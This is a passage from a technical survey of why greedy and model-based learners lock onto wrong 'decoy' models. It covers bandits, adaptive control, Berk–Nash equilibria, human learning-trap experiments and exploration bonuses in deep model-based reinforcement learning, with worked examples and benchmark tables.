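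Greedy learners succeed on problems without decoys because those problems are easy. Slivkins and colleagues show that any sensible algorithm succeeds on them, provided it stops picking an arm once it is confident of that arm's value and knows that the arm is inferior. If a greedy agent does well in a test environment, the environment may simply have no decoys, which would make it a poor place to compare methods of exploration.

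### Policies instead of arms

A robot or a game-playing agent follows a policy over many steps and sees much more than its reward. Slivkins and colleagues extend the result to a general setting in which the agent picks a policy $\pi$ in each round and receives a reward $r$ and an observation $o$. This setting includes episodic reinforcement learning, where the agent starts over after each attempt at a task and $o$ can be the full record of states and actions in that attempt.

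A model $M$ now gives the probability of every possible reward and observation under every policy. The greedy learner picks the model with the highest *likelihood*, the one that gives the highest probability to everything observed so far, and follows that model's best policy. Under its own best policy, a decoy must match the true model's whole distribution of rewards and observations, not just the average reward.

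The comparison between the true model $M^*$ and the decoy depends on the ratio of their likelihoods:

$$\frac{\mathcal{L}_t(M^*)}{\mathcal{L}_t(M_{\text{dec}})}=\prod_{s<t}\frac{P_{M^*}(r_s,o_s\mid\pi_s)}{P_{M_{\text{dec}}}(r_s,o_s\mid\pi_s)}.$$

Whenever the agent follows the decoy's best policy, both models assign the same probability to whatever happens, so the ratio between them does not change. If the decoy is ahead when the agent starts choosing for itself, further rounds of that policy will not change its lead.

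When the true model and a wrong one disagree about a policy, following that policy favours the true model on average. The logarithm of the ratio grows by at least $\Gamma$ in expectation, where $\Gamma$ in this setting is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence between models that differ. If there are no decoys, every wrong model that recommends an inferior policy therefore becomes less likely relative to the true one, on average, each time the agent follows that policy. Such models are eventually ruled out, and regret is again logarithmic.

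To prove that a decoy can become the best-fitting model, Slivkins and colleagues consider warm-up data generated by the decoy instead of the real world. With enough such data, the decoy would almost certainly fit best. They assume that no result is more than $B$ times as likely under one model as under another, so the real world could produce any dataset the decoy could, with a smaller but positive probability. They also have to rule out third models that predict different results for the decoy's policy than the decoy does. As the agent follows that policy, the fit of these models worsens on average relative to the decoy's, and with positive probability none of them ever catches up.

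A decoy has to match everything the agent observes, so richer observations leave fewer decoys. If the delivery robot could see the right-hand door from the left-hand one, and regularly saw people walk through it, a model in which that door always sticks would mispredict what the robot saw. But extra observations help only if they reveal something about the actions the agent isn't taking, so a better camera pointed at the left-hand door would make no difference.

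### One failed run

A small version of the bacterial problem shows how likely a permanent trap can be. It covers only moments when the gradient is already positive. The agent knows that a tumble leaves the gradient positive 50% of the time, but it has two candidate models of running. In the true model, a run leaves the gradient positive 95% of the time, and in the other, only 5%. The agent's warm-up data consist of a single run.

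The wrong model is a decoy. It predicts the results of tumbling exactly, but it ranks tumbling above running, which is actually much better.

The warm-up run has a 5% chance of failing. If it fails, the wrong model, which gave failure a 95% probability, leads the true model by 19 to 1, and the agent tumbles. Both models give every later tumble the same 50% chance of success, so the odds stay at 19 to 1. One successful run would bring the models level, and a second would put the true model ahead by 19 to 1, but the agent keeps tumbling and never runs again.

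There is also a small chance of getting trapped later. If the warm-up run succeeds, the true model leads by 19 to 1 and the agent runs. Each success multiplies that lead by 19 and each failure divides it by 19. The agent switches to tumbling only if, at some point, it has had two more failures than successes since the warm-up (assuming it runs when the models are level). By the standard formula for a gambler's chance of going broke, the probability of this is $(1/19)^2$, or about 0.3%. The total chance of permanent lock-in is

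$$0.05+0.95\times\frac{1}{361}=\frac{1}{19}\approx5.3\%.$$

More warm-up data reduce the risk quickly but never to zero:

| Warm-up runs | Chance of permanent lock-in |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.76% |
| 5 | 0.12% |

A trapped agent gets a positive gradient 45 percentage points less often than it could, which adds up to about 4,500 missed successes in 10,000 steps. Averaged over all agents with one warm-up run, the loss is only about 237. Few agents are close to that average, since 18 in 19 lose almost nothing and the rest lose nearly half of the successes they could have had.

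The rate is far below the 36% in the simulation by Tschantz and colleagues. Their agents started from random beliefs, many of them badly wrong, whereas this agent starts from one sample drawn from the real world.

### Fine print

The full theorem requires a finite set of candidate models. For infinite sets, Slivkins and colleagues have a partial result that covers bandits with a finite number of arms. Its conditions for success and failure both include a margin $\varepsilon$. The greedy learner succeeds if knowing an inferior arm's value to within $\varepsilon$ is enough to show that the arm is inferior. It can fail if there is a decoy such that every function within $\varepsilon$ of it is also a candidate. Some problems meet neither condition and remain undecided. In an infinite set, the best-fitting model may keep changing slightly forever, but the learner can still be stuck, because the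 same arm may be best under all those models.

The theorems also assume that the true model is among the candidates, so they give no guarantee when all the candidates are wrong, as is normal in engineering.

A failure with positive probability may still almost never happen. For bandits, the proven lower limit on $p_{\text{dec}}$ has the form $e^{-O(K/\Gamma^2)}$. With ten arms and a gap of 0.1, $K/\Gamma^2$ is 1,000, and $e^{-1000}$ has more than 400 zeros after the decimal point. The real chance can be much higher than the limit, and in the running and tumbling example it was one in nineteen. But we can't tell from the theorem alone whether failure is common or so rare that nobody will ever see it. The guarantee of success has a similar weakness. With the same numbers, the factor in front of the logarithm is $(K/\Gamma)^2=10{,}000$, so a greedy learner could waste a great many rounds before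 it succeeds.

The two halves of the theorem also treat warm-up data differently. A problem counts as a success if regret grows slowly after every possible set of warm-up data, and as a failure if regret grows linearly after at least one. A problem can therefore count as a failure even when plenty of warm-up data would make the trap very rare.

Whether a problem has a decoy depends on the true model, which the agent doesn't know. But before the agent starts, a designer can treat each candidate in turn as the truth and check whether another candidate would be a decoy for it.

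### When structure helps

Slivkins and colleagues ran that kind of check on several standard families of bandit problem. In the simplest bandits, the arms' average rewards are unrelated. When a known structure relates them, an agent could learn about one arm by playing another, but for most of the structures they examined, this doesn't help enough.

In a *linear bandit*, each arm is a list of numbers, and its average reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. For example, suppose an agent sets two switches, each up (+1) or down (−1), and the true weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The best setting is both up, which gives a reward of 1, but the agent has settled on "first up, second down", which gives 0.5. Weights of 0.25 and −0.25 are a decoy, because they also predict 0.5 for that setting but make it the best of the four. Repeating the setting only gives the agent the same equation,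 $w_1-w_2=0.5$, which isn't enough to determine both weights. Slivkins and colleagues show that almost every linear bandit with two or more weights has such a decoy.

In a *Lipschitz bandit*, similar arms have similar rewards, with a known limit on how fast the reward can change between arms. A baker choosing an oven temperature has roughly this problem. Suppose the greedy baker settles on 180 degrees when 220 would be better. The results at 180 are consistent with a model in which the reward peaks at 180 and declines steadily on either side, so that model is a decoy. A decoy can have its peak at any arm whose reward is above zero and below the best. So again almost every instance has a decoy, and the same is true if the reward is a polynomial curve.

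Varied circumstances can lead a greedy learner to correct a wrong model. In a *contextual bandit*, the agent sees some information, the context, before each choice. Suppose that on some days the second switch has twice its usual effect, and the agent knows which days. On those days, the true reward for "first up, second down" is $0.75-2\times0.25=0.25$, but the wrong model predicts $0.25+2\times0.25=0.75$. The observed reward gives the agent a second equation, so it can solve for both weights without deliberately exploring.

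Slivkins and colleagues prove that a linear contextual bandit has no decoys if each arm's context varies in every dimension and independently of the other arms' contexts. Even tiny variations are enough in the long run. Earlier researchers had found that greedy learners do well when random noise perturbs the contexts, but their regret bounds were proportional to one over the size of the noise, so less variation means slower learning.

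Varied contexts can fail to rescue a greedy learner if one option has a feature that no other option shares. For instance, a greedy prescriber might underrate the only medicine that contains a certain ingredient, and results from other medicines provide no information about that ingredient, however much the patients vary. Varied contexts also fail to help in almost all Lipschitz problems, because a result in one place provides little information about places far away. Slivkins and colleagues conclude that a greedy learner seems to need both diverse contexts and a formula with a limited number of unknowns, so that local results determine the whole model. They also note that large experiments with greedy learners have had mixed results, which is consistent with this conclusion.

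### Do people fall for decoys?

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called the human version of this asymmetry the "hot stove effect". The name refers to Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove once and then avoids cold ones too. Denrell and March proposed the effect as another explanation for behaviour that looks like a dislike of risk or resistance to change. A person or organisation with no such dislike could still avoid a risky option after an unlucky start.

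Denrell later showed, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, that a bias remains even when learners only choose a poorly rated option less often, rather than avoiding it completely. If good luck makes them overestimate an option, they sample it more and correct the error, but if bad luck makes them underestimate it, they sample it less and the error lasts longer. An agent that occasionally tries every option can therefore escape permanent lock-in and still be too pessimistic on average.

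Rich and Gureckis (2015) note in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* that researchers have had surprising difficulty producing the effect in the laboratory with a single uncertain option. Rich and Gureckis found a much clearer trap by making people generalise.

They asked 101 people to play a beekeeper who visits hives and decides whether to harvest honey. The 16 kinds of cartoon bee differed in four features, such as the number of legs or the pattern on the body. The dangerous bees were the four kinds with a particular combination of two features, such as spots and antennae. Harvesting always earned two cents from friendly bees and lost ten from dangerous ones, and avoiding a hive earned nothing.

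A player who gets stung by a few spotted bees may conclude that all spotted bees are dangerous. This rule is a decoy. The player harvests only from bees without spots, and they all turn out to be friendly, as predicted. But the player also avoids the friendly spotted bees and earns a third less than they would with the best rule.

Half the design tested whether missing feedback was to blame. When participants avoided a hive, the first group learned nothing about it, while the second was told what would have happened. After 64 rounds, both groups took a test without feedback. The first group made the right decision 71.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for the second. The first group's decisions also followed a one-feature rule more closely. Asked which features mattered, 22.9% of the first group and 40.4% of the second named the right pair, though the statistical evidence for that difference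 was borderline.

The group with less feedback harvested more often than the others in the first 16 rounds, which suggests that its members were gathering information and not being purely greedy, but they stopped too early.

Rich and Gureckis had also simulated the task with a standard model of how people learn categories. The simulated learners fell into the trap if they received feedback only on hives they approached. They didn't if they received the same amount of feedback on hives picked at random, so the trap came from which results they saw rather than how many. It also disappeared when the researchers switched off the learners' ability to focus on the most useful features, although those learners then took longer to avoid dangerous bees. Generalising from one case to another causes the trap here, even though it keeps a greedy learner from getting stuck in a linear contextual bandit.

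*The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018), which reports a larger series of experiments, named this a "learning trap", a false belief that stays stable despite extensive experience. About 45% of participants in those experiments settled on a one-feature rule and only about 20% learned the right one, according to *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2024). FORRT's replication database lists two successful replications of *The limits of learning* by other teams. In one, the effect was 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 in the original.

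More practice doesn't seem to free people. Budiono and colleagues gave 19 trapped participants another 64 rounds, and none found the right rule. They also let 25 trapped participants watch the choices, but not the results, of a computer program that followed the right rule, and about a third escaped. *Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2025) reports five later experiments in which watching a partner with the right rule again helped some people, but most stayed trapped.

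## Incomplete learning in control theory and economics

Control engineers encountered decoys in the 1970s. A controller that estimates how a machine works while running it is in the same feedback loop as the delivery robot. The obvious design was a certainty-equivalent, or greedy, controller.

*Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (Mete, Singh and colleagues, 2020) traces the problem back to Mandl, who showed in 1974 that this design is safe if any two candidate models predict different results for every action in every state. Every action then helps to distinguish the true model from the others. Few interesting problems meet this condition. Even the two-door problem doesn't, because two models that differ only about the right-hand door make the same predictions about the left.

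Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains, I*, worked out what happens without Mandl's condition. A controlled Markov chain is a system that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its current state and the control. The controller has a finite list of candidate models and a fixed rule for choosing the control under each. At every step it finds the most likely model so far and follows that model's rule. Borkar and Varaiya proved that the estimate settles on some model $\hat M$ for which

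$$\hat M\big(s' \mid s, \pi_{\hat M}(s)\big) = M^*\big(s' \mid s, \pi_{\hat M}(s)\big) \quad \text{for all } s, s'.$$

Here $M^*$ is the true model, $\pi_{\hat M}$ is the rule that goes with $\hat M$, and $s'$ is the state that follows $s$. The model $\hat M$ is right about how the system behaves under $\pi_{\hat M}$, but it may be wrong about everything else. Engineers call a system together with its controller a closed loop, so this is called *closed-loop identification*.

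Controlling a room's temperature shows how different two such models can be. Let $x$ be the room's deviation from its target temperature and $u$ the heating or cooling applied. The next deviation is $ax + bu$ plus random draughts, and the controller tries to minimise the average of $x^2 + u^2$. In the real room, $a = 0.35$ and $b = 0.2$, so most of a deviation disappears by itself and heating or cooling has little effect. Suppose the controller estimates $a = 1$ and $b = 1.5$, which describes a room where deviations persist and heating or cooling has a large effect. The best rule for the estimated room is $u = -0.5x$. When the real room is 4 degrees too warm, the controller sets $u = -2$. Its model predicts that the next deviation will be $4 - 3 = 1$ degree on average, and the true average is also $1.4 - 0.4 = 1$ degree. Under this rule the two models agree for every deviation, so the data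 it produces can't separate them. The real room needs hardly any control, and the average of $x^2 + u^2$ stays about 18% above its minimum for as long as the controller runs.

According to *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021), Becker and colleagues proved in 1985 that estimates for one broad class of linear systems can converge to false values with positive probability.

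Kumar and Becker noticed in 1982 that if each model's rule is the best one for that model, the surviving model's estimate of the best achievable reward can be too low but never too high. The reasoning is the same as for decoys in bandits. In the heater example, the lowest achievable cost under the wrong model is 1.33 per step (with draughts of variance 1), but the real minimum is 1.13. To correct this, Kumar and Becker used an estimator deliberately biased towards optimistic models. *Optimistic World Models* (2026) describes the same failure as a basic problem for today's deep model-based agents.

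### Experiments that fade away

A learner can get stuck even if it never completely stops experimenting. *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2017) studies a learner that chooses a control $x_t$ in each period and observes $y_t = \theta x_t$ plus noise, where $\theta$ is unknown. In one application, a doctor adjusts a dose. Here $x_t$ would be the difference between the chosen dose and a standard dose with a known effect, and $\theta$ would be how strongly patients respond to a change in dose.

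In Keskin and Zeevi's main example, the learner sets the control $x_t$ to its latest estimate of $\theta$ minus 1. If the estimate is exactly 1, the control is zero and the observation is pure noise, whatever the value of $\theta$. They set the true value to 2.5 and the noise's standard deviation to 3, then simulated 2,000 learners. In 20% of the runs, the estimate settled at 1. They extended the runs from 10,000 periods to 30,000, and none of these estimates moved away from 1.

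For example, suppose the first observation, made with a control of 1, gives an estimate of 1.1. The next control is only 0.1. On average, the next observation moves the estimate 0.014 towards the truth, while noise typically moves it about 0.3 either way. If the noise pushes the estimate closer to 1, the following observation contains even less information.

The total information is proportional to $\sum_t x_t^2$. Keskin and Zeevi prove that the estimate converges to the truth if this sum grows without limit, and to the uninformative value if it doesn't. For a broad class of control rules, the second outcome has positive probability, so a learner can run infinitely many experiments and still gather only finite information.

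In 1976, Anderson and Taylor conjectured from simulations of a similar problem that the estimates would converge to the truth. Lai and Robbins found a counterexample six years later.

A learner can still get stuck when $\theta$ changes over time. When Keskin and Zeevi made $\theta$ rise and fall between 2.5 and 4.5, about 20% of the learners settled at 1, because a control near zero reveals almost nothing about the change. The learner does escape if $\theta$ moves away from the uninformative value fast enough, and it never gets stuck if the designer can exclude that value from the possible estimates in advance.

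### Giving up on purpose

All these learners treat their latest estimate as certain. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) considers a much more sophisticated agent, a Bayesian that plans ahead. The agent gives each candidate model a probability and updates these probabilities as results come in. It discounts later rewards, but takes into account that the results of each choice could improve later choices. Rothschild found that even an agent that plans optimally can stop trying the better option forever. He called this *incomplete learning*, the term that Keskin and Zeevi later borrowed. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) cites later work by McLennan and by Easley and Kiefer, which also found that when experimenting is costly, an agent that acts optimally may end up with wrong beliefs.

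Suppose the delivery robot now knows that the left door opens on 60% of tries. The right door is either good and opens on 90% of tries, or bad and opens on 10%, and the robot considers both equally likely. In fact, the right door is good. A greedy robot expects the right door to open half the time, so it never tries that door.

Now suppose the robot plans ahead and values a successful exit tomorrow at $\gamma = 0.9$ times one today. It tries the right door first, because a success would probably mean that it had found the better door and could keep using it. Each success multiplies the odds that the right door is good by nine, and each failure divides them by nine. For this robot, the right door is worth trying only while the probability that it is good exceeds about 18%. If the first try fails, that probability drops from 50% to 10%, so the robot goes left the next morning and never tries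 the right door again.

| Value of an exit tomorrow relative to today ($\gamma$) | When the robot gives up on the right door | Chance of giving up on a good door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | Before trying it | 100% |
| 0.9 | Failures lead successes by 1 | 11% |
| 0.99 | Failures lead successes by 2 | 1.2% |
| 0.999 | Failures lead successes by 3 | 0.14% |

Patience makes the trap rarer, but the chance stays above zero for any $\gamma$ below 1.

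The robot with $\gamma = 0.9$ made no obvious mistake. If it worked in thousands of buildings, half of them with good right-hand doors, one in ten of the doors it gave up on would be good, which matches the probability it assigns. Given that probability and its discounting, trying the door again would lose more than it gained. So lock-in is not always a mistake by the agent's own criteria. The building's owner may care about exits years from now and could still object to the result, but the fault would then lie in the choice of $\gamma$.

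### A prior that patience can't overcome

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, constructed a case in which even extreme patience does not help. Their agent is AIXI, a theoretical ideal that no real computer could run. AIXI starts with a *universal prior*, which gives some probability to every computable environment, so it never rules out the truth in advance as long as the real world is computable. It then plans optimally.

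Leike and Hutter start with any computable policy $\pi$, however bad, and an ordinary universal prior. They add an environment that behaves as that prior predicts for as long as the agent follows $\pi$. If the agent ever deviates, this environment gives zero reward forever. They call that outcome "hell" and the combined prior *dogmatic*.

The combined prior gives the threatening environment a share of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and the ordinary prior a share of $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, for a small $\varepsilon$. While the agent follows $\pi$, both parts give the same probability to everything that happens, so the shares never change. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and deviating earns no reward in the threatening environment, so the expected value of deviating is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. Following $\pi$ is therefore better whenever the agent expects it to earn more than $\varepsilon$.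 With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the agent gives the threatening environment a probability of about 95% and sticks to any policy $\pi$ that it expects to earn more than 5% of the maximum.

The robot's experiment at the right door used up a morning or two, which is a small loss to a patient agent. If AIXI deviated from $\pi$, it would probably lose all the reward it could ever get afterwards, and being more patient wouldn't make deviating more worthwhile.

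Leike and Hutter designed this prior to cause problems, and their proof doesn't show that a more natural prior would have the same effect. It does rule out a general guarantee for agents that plan optimally and give the truth some probability. They note that adding an exploration rule or some optimism can reduce the problem. But an agent with the dogmatic prior would then be taking actions that its own model predicts will almost certainly be disastrous, and in a world with irreversible disasters that prediction might be correct.

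### When every candidate is wrong

So far the true model has always been among the candidates. Borkar and Varaiya discussed the alternative briefly, and Esponda and Pouzo developed a general theory of it. Their central concept is the *Berk–Nash equilibrium*. For a single agent, it consists of a policy $\sigma$ and a belief about the model that meet two conditions:

- the policy is optimal given the belief;
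- the belief gives positive probability only to the models that best fit the data this policy produces.

The best-fitting models are the ones that minimise

$$K(\sigma,\theta) = \sum_x \sigma(x)\, \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{Q(y \mid x)}{Q_\theta(y \mid x)}\right],$$

where $\sigma(x)$ is how often the agent takes action $x$. $Q$ gives the true probabilities of each result $y$, $Q_\theta$ gives those of model $\theta$, and the average is over the true results. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, weighted by the agent's own choices. Esponda and Pouzo extended the concept to problems with changing states in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2015), where the weights become the visitation distribution.

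A decoy predicts the results of its own policy perfectly, so its $K$ is zero. As *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) points out, a Berk–Nash equilibrium requires only the smallest available $K$, which may be well above zero. An agent can therefore settle on a model that its own data contradict, because the other candidates fit worse.

Bad equilibria can exist even when the true model is among the candidates. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (2026) gives an example in which the average result is a linear function of the action $x$, and the agent's best action equals the slope it believes in. Suppose the true line is $10 + 10x$. An agent that believes in $34 + 4x$ chooses $x = 4$ and expects 50, which is also the true average. Every other slope in the allowed range has an intercept that makes the agent's prediction match the true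 average at its chosen action, so the wrong equilibria form a curve.

More data can't rescue an agent whose candidates are all wrong, as Esponda and Pouzo show with two models. If the agent keeps to policy $\sigma$, then after $t$ observations the odds of model 2 against model 1 are roughly their starting odds multiplied by

$$e^{-t\,[K(\sigma,\theta_2)-K(\sigma,\theta_1)]}.$$

As $t$ grows, the agent becomes more certain of the model with the smaller $K$. But $K$ doesn't depend on $t$ for either model, so neither gets closer to the truth.

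Esponda and Pouzo illustrate the theory with a monopolist who can charge a price of 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, so average revenue is 68 or 20. The monopolist assumes that sales are $a - b \times \text{price}$, with $a$ between 33 and 40 and $b$ between 3 and 3.5. The true values of $a$ and $b$ are 42 and 4, which are outside these ranges.

If the monopolist always charges 2, the best-fitting line has $a = 40$ and $b = 3$. That line predicts a revenue of 100 at a price of 10, so the monopolist raises the price. If the monopolist always charges 10, every best-fitting line predicts a revenue of more than 50 at a price of 2, so the monopolist lowers the price again. The only equilibrium is to charge 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and 10 in the other one. The best fit is then $a = 40$ and $b = 10/3$, which predicts the same revenue, about 67, at both prices.

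The monopolist in this equilibrium samples both prices forever and stays wrong about both. The loss is small, about 2% of revenue. Forced exploration, such as charging 10 in a tenth of all periods, would move the best fit to $a = 40$ and $b = 3.5$, which correctly favours the low price, but the experiments would cost more than three times as much as the original mistake. It would be cheaper to gather such data for a while, fit the model once and then stop updating it. If the monopolist kept updating after the experiments ended, its own low prices would eventually pull the fit back.

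Esponda and Pouzo prove that if an agent's behaviour converges, it converges to a Berk–Nash equilibrium, but the theory doesn't guarantee that it will converge.

### When a wrong model does no harm

Esponda and Pouzo also compare two taxpayers who misunderstand a progressive tax, which takes a larger share of higher incomes. Both think they pay the same tax on each extra pound, whatever their income. The first assumes that the tax is a fixed share of income and learns the average rate. The tax on the next pound is higher than that, so this taxpayer works too hard. The second fits a straight line for tax against income that need not start at zero. Its slope matches the expected tax on the next pound around the taxpayer's actual income, so this taxpayer works the right amount. The line is wrong about most other incomes, but the choice of effort doesn't depend on them.

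Some controllers have this kind of protection built in. Suppose using the heater is free, so the only aim is to keep the deviation $x$ small. A controller with estimates $\hat a$ and $\hat b$ sets $u = -(\hat a/\hat b)\,x$. Its model predicts that this will remove the whole deviation, apart from the effect of draughts, but a fraction $a - b\,\hat a/\hat b$ actually remains. If that fraction isn't zero, the prediction is wrong and the error shows up in the data. If it is zero, then $\hat a/\hat b = a/b$ and the control is optimal, even if both estimates are twice their true values, so the problem has no decoys.

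Engineers call a controller that tunes itself in this way a *self-tuning regulator*. Praly, Lin and Kumar (1989) credit Åström and Wittenmark with pioneering the analysis of which values such controllers can settle on. The protection is lost when the goal includes the cost of heating, because the best control then no longer depends only on the ratio $a/b$, and the controller can settle on decoys again.

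Even then, a little random noise is enough to remove them. *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (Simchowitz and Foster, 2020) studies the general version of the heater problem, with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Under a fixed linear rule, many different systems produce the same data. If the controller adds small random changes to $u$, it can learn $b$ from the room's response to them, and then $a$ from the rest of the data.

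A rough calculation shows why this adds little loss. Noise of variance $v$ adds a loss proportional to $v$ at each step, or $vT$ over $T$ steps, and reduces the squared error of the estimate to about $1/(vT)$. Mania and colleagues showed in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* that the extra loss from acting on a wrong estimate is proportional to the square of its error, so over $T$ steps it adds up to about $1/v$. The total, $vT + 1/v$, is smallest when $v = 1/\sqrt{T}$. It then grows only like $\sqrt{T}$, so the average extra loss per step shrinks towards zero.

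Simchowitz and Foster proved that no algorithm can do better than $\sqrt{T}$ in general. Added noise also achieves the best possible dependence on the number of state variables and controls, so more sophisticated exploration could improve on it only a little. Noise works this well because the system is linear, so its response to a small nudge shows how it would respond to a large one. In Sutton's maze, an agent that takes a random step off its usual path learns nothing about a gap several squares away. Simchowitz and Foster note that in problems with discrete states and actions, the time this approach needs can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

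## Performance plateaus in deep model-based reinforcement learning

Most of the theorems about decoys concern a finite list of candidate models or a linear system. Deep model-based agents use neural networks as world models, and a network can also be inaccurate because it fits its data badly or generalises in odd ways. Only experiments can show whether bad bootstraps are what limits these agents' performance.

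In *Benchmarking Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2019) found that agents with learned models stopped improving well below the level that planners reached with a true model, even when given more data. They called this the *dynamics bottleneck*.

A bad bootstrap would produce such a plateau, but so would many other faults. Two signs together would point to a bad bootstrap: the model predicts the agent's own experience well but predicts the results of better behaviour poorly, and the same learner improves when it also gets data from that better behaviour.

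### Eleven algorithms on 18 tasks

Wang, Bao and colleagues ran 11 model-based algorithms and four model-free ones, which have no world model, on 18 simulated tasks ranging from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid run. They ran each algorithm four times per task, with a different random seed each time. After 200,000 steps, the two groups of algorithms performed about equally well. The team then ran the faster algorithms for 1 million steps on four tasks.

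One of these was PETS, which trains several neural networks to predict the next state. At every step it simulates many action sequences, concentrates its search around the best ones, and executes the first action of the best sequence it finds. It averages the predicted reward over its networks and adds no bonus for gaining information, so it is close to a greedy agent.

| Task | PETS, 200,000 steps | PETS, 1 million steps | Same kind of planner with true dynamics | Best model-free agent, 1 million steps |
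|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,795 | 2,876 | 14,777 | 6,096 |
| Walker2D | 260 | 1,932 | 7,720 | 3,941 |
| Hopper | 1,125 | 288 | 3,232 | 3,020 |
| Ant | 1,166 | 1,675 | 12,115 | 3,074 |

The plateau is clearest on HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional, two-legged runner, where five times as much data raised the score by only 3%. The HalfCheetah score for the planner with true dynamics is unreliable, because its standard deviation across the runs was 13,964, almost as large as the average. The gaps on Walker2D and Ant are more reliable, since the same planner's standard deviations there were 487 and 210.

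The average scores reported by Wang, Bao and colleagues are more mixed than their conclusion that more data does not improve performance. Across the four model-based algorithms and four tasks, the average score was higher at 1 million steps than at 200,000 in nine of 16 cases and lower in seven. PETS improved more than sevenfold on Walker2D. SLBO, which trains a policy on experience simulated in its model, went from −742 to 2,963 on Hopper and nearly matched the best model-free agent. The two model-free algorithms improved on every task.

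A simple bad bootstrap doesn't explain the falling scores either, because lock-in would keep a score roughly level. On Walker2D, the algorithm ME-TRPO fell from −1,609 to −2,947, which is worse than acting at random (−2,457). At least some of these agents must have had another problem.

Planning can also fail when the model is perfect. In the MountainCar task, a weak car has to roll backwards up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other. PETS scored −57.9, and the same kind of planner scored −58.0 with the true dynamics. The best model-free agent scored 52.6. Both planners presumably looked too few steps ahead to account for the benefit of rolling backwards.

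### Two untested explanations

Wang, Bao and colleagues offered two possible explanations for the plateau and tested neither. The first is that prediction errors build up over a simulated sequence. Suppose a robot can walk without ever falling, but its model gives it a 1% chance of falling at each step. The model is nearly right about any single step, yet it gives the robot only a 74% chance of still being upright after 30 steps. More data should gradually shrink the error per step, so if this explanation is right, performance should improve slowly, unless the network has reached the limit of what it can fit.

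The second explanation is that the policy and the model are coupled, which they said makes agents "more prone to performance local-minima". They added that model-based methods of the time had barely addressed exploration.

The benchmark's robustness tests bear on this indirectly, because they added noise to the agents' actions, which is a crude form of exploration. On HalfCheetah, SLBO scored 496 points higher with strong noise but 367 points lower with weak noise, and PETS scored 368 points lower at either noise level. The team attributed the occasional gains to the agents' limited exploration without noise. With four runs each, the results are too erratic to support much of a conclusion.

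### Rewarding the planner for exploring

A year later, in *Planning with Exploration*, a different team (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presented the coupling as an established mechanism and built an agent, MOPE2, to break the cycle.

MOPE2 uses the same kind of model and planner as PETS but adds a bonus to the predicted reward. It scores a simulated sequence of $T = 30$ steps by

$$J=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\Big[r(s_t,a_t)+\beta\,\mathcal{H}\big(\hat p(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

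Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the predicted next state, which increases as the prediction spreads out, and $\beta$ is the weight of the bonus. The entropy mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, so in a noisy world the agent could keep seeking randomness it can never learn to predict.

The weight is zero for the first 50,000 steps, rises linearly to 1 at 300,000 steps, and stays there. Many agents explore most at the start, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues reasoned that an untrained model's uncertainty estimates would also be wrong and would send the agent to the wrong places.

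They ran each agent eight times on four tasks, for 1 million steps per run:

| Task | PETS | MOPE2 | Best model-free agent | PETS levelled off at | MOPE2 levelled off at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,522 | 18,470 | 18,884 | 300,000 steps | 780,000 steps |
| Ant | 1,383 | 3,441 | 4,374 | 320,000 steps | 700,000 steps |
| Walker2D | 1,198 | 3,544 | 4,712 | 250,000 steps | 750,000 steps |
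| Cheetah | 2,773 | 4,388 | 4,697 | 330,000 steps | 590,000 steps |

These scores are not comparable with those from the 2019 benchmark because the setups differ. SAC, a widely used model-free algorithm, scored 16,105 on HalfCheetah here but 6,096 in the benchmark.

In this experiment, the difference is large on all four tasks, and MOPE2 kept making use of new data long after PETS had stopped. One would expect this if PETS lacked informative data. However, SLBO scored 9,619 on HalfCheetah without an exploration bonus, far above PETS, so factors other than exploration can also raise the plateau.

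In an ablation on Ant and Walker2D, the team removed the schedule and gave agents the full bonus from the start. These agents kept improving but did far worse than agents with the schedule. This supports introducing the bonus gradually, but it doesn't test the bonus itself. A better test of the bonus was to vary its maximum weight on the same two tasks. Performance rose as the maximum approached 1, changed little beyond that, and dropped on Ant at 2.

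Wang, Zhang and colleagues showed that MOPE2's actions on Ant became more varied than those of PETS, but they never measured whether exploration made the model more accurate. Varied actions don't necessarily correct the errors that matter. A more direct test would have trained one model on MOPE2's data and another on PETS's data, then run the same planner with each.

They also derived a bound on the gap between the true and predicted reward of a simulated sequence, and argued from it that more diverse data would help. The bound is

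$$\frac{(1-\gamma^T)\,\epsilon_r}{1-\gamma}+\frac{2r_{\max}(\gamma-\gamma^T)\,\epsilon_m}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\epsilon_r$ is the largest error in predicted reward for any state and action, $\epsilon_m$ is the largest error in predicting one step, and $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The derivation compares the model with the world from the same previous state at every step, so it leaves out the build-up of errors. If the walking robot earns 1 for every step it stays upright, its true total over 30 steps is 30 and its model predicts about 26. With almost no discounting, the formula allows a gap of only 0.58. So the case for MOPE2 rests on its scores.

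### Accurate models that choose badly

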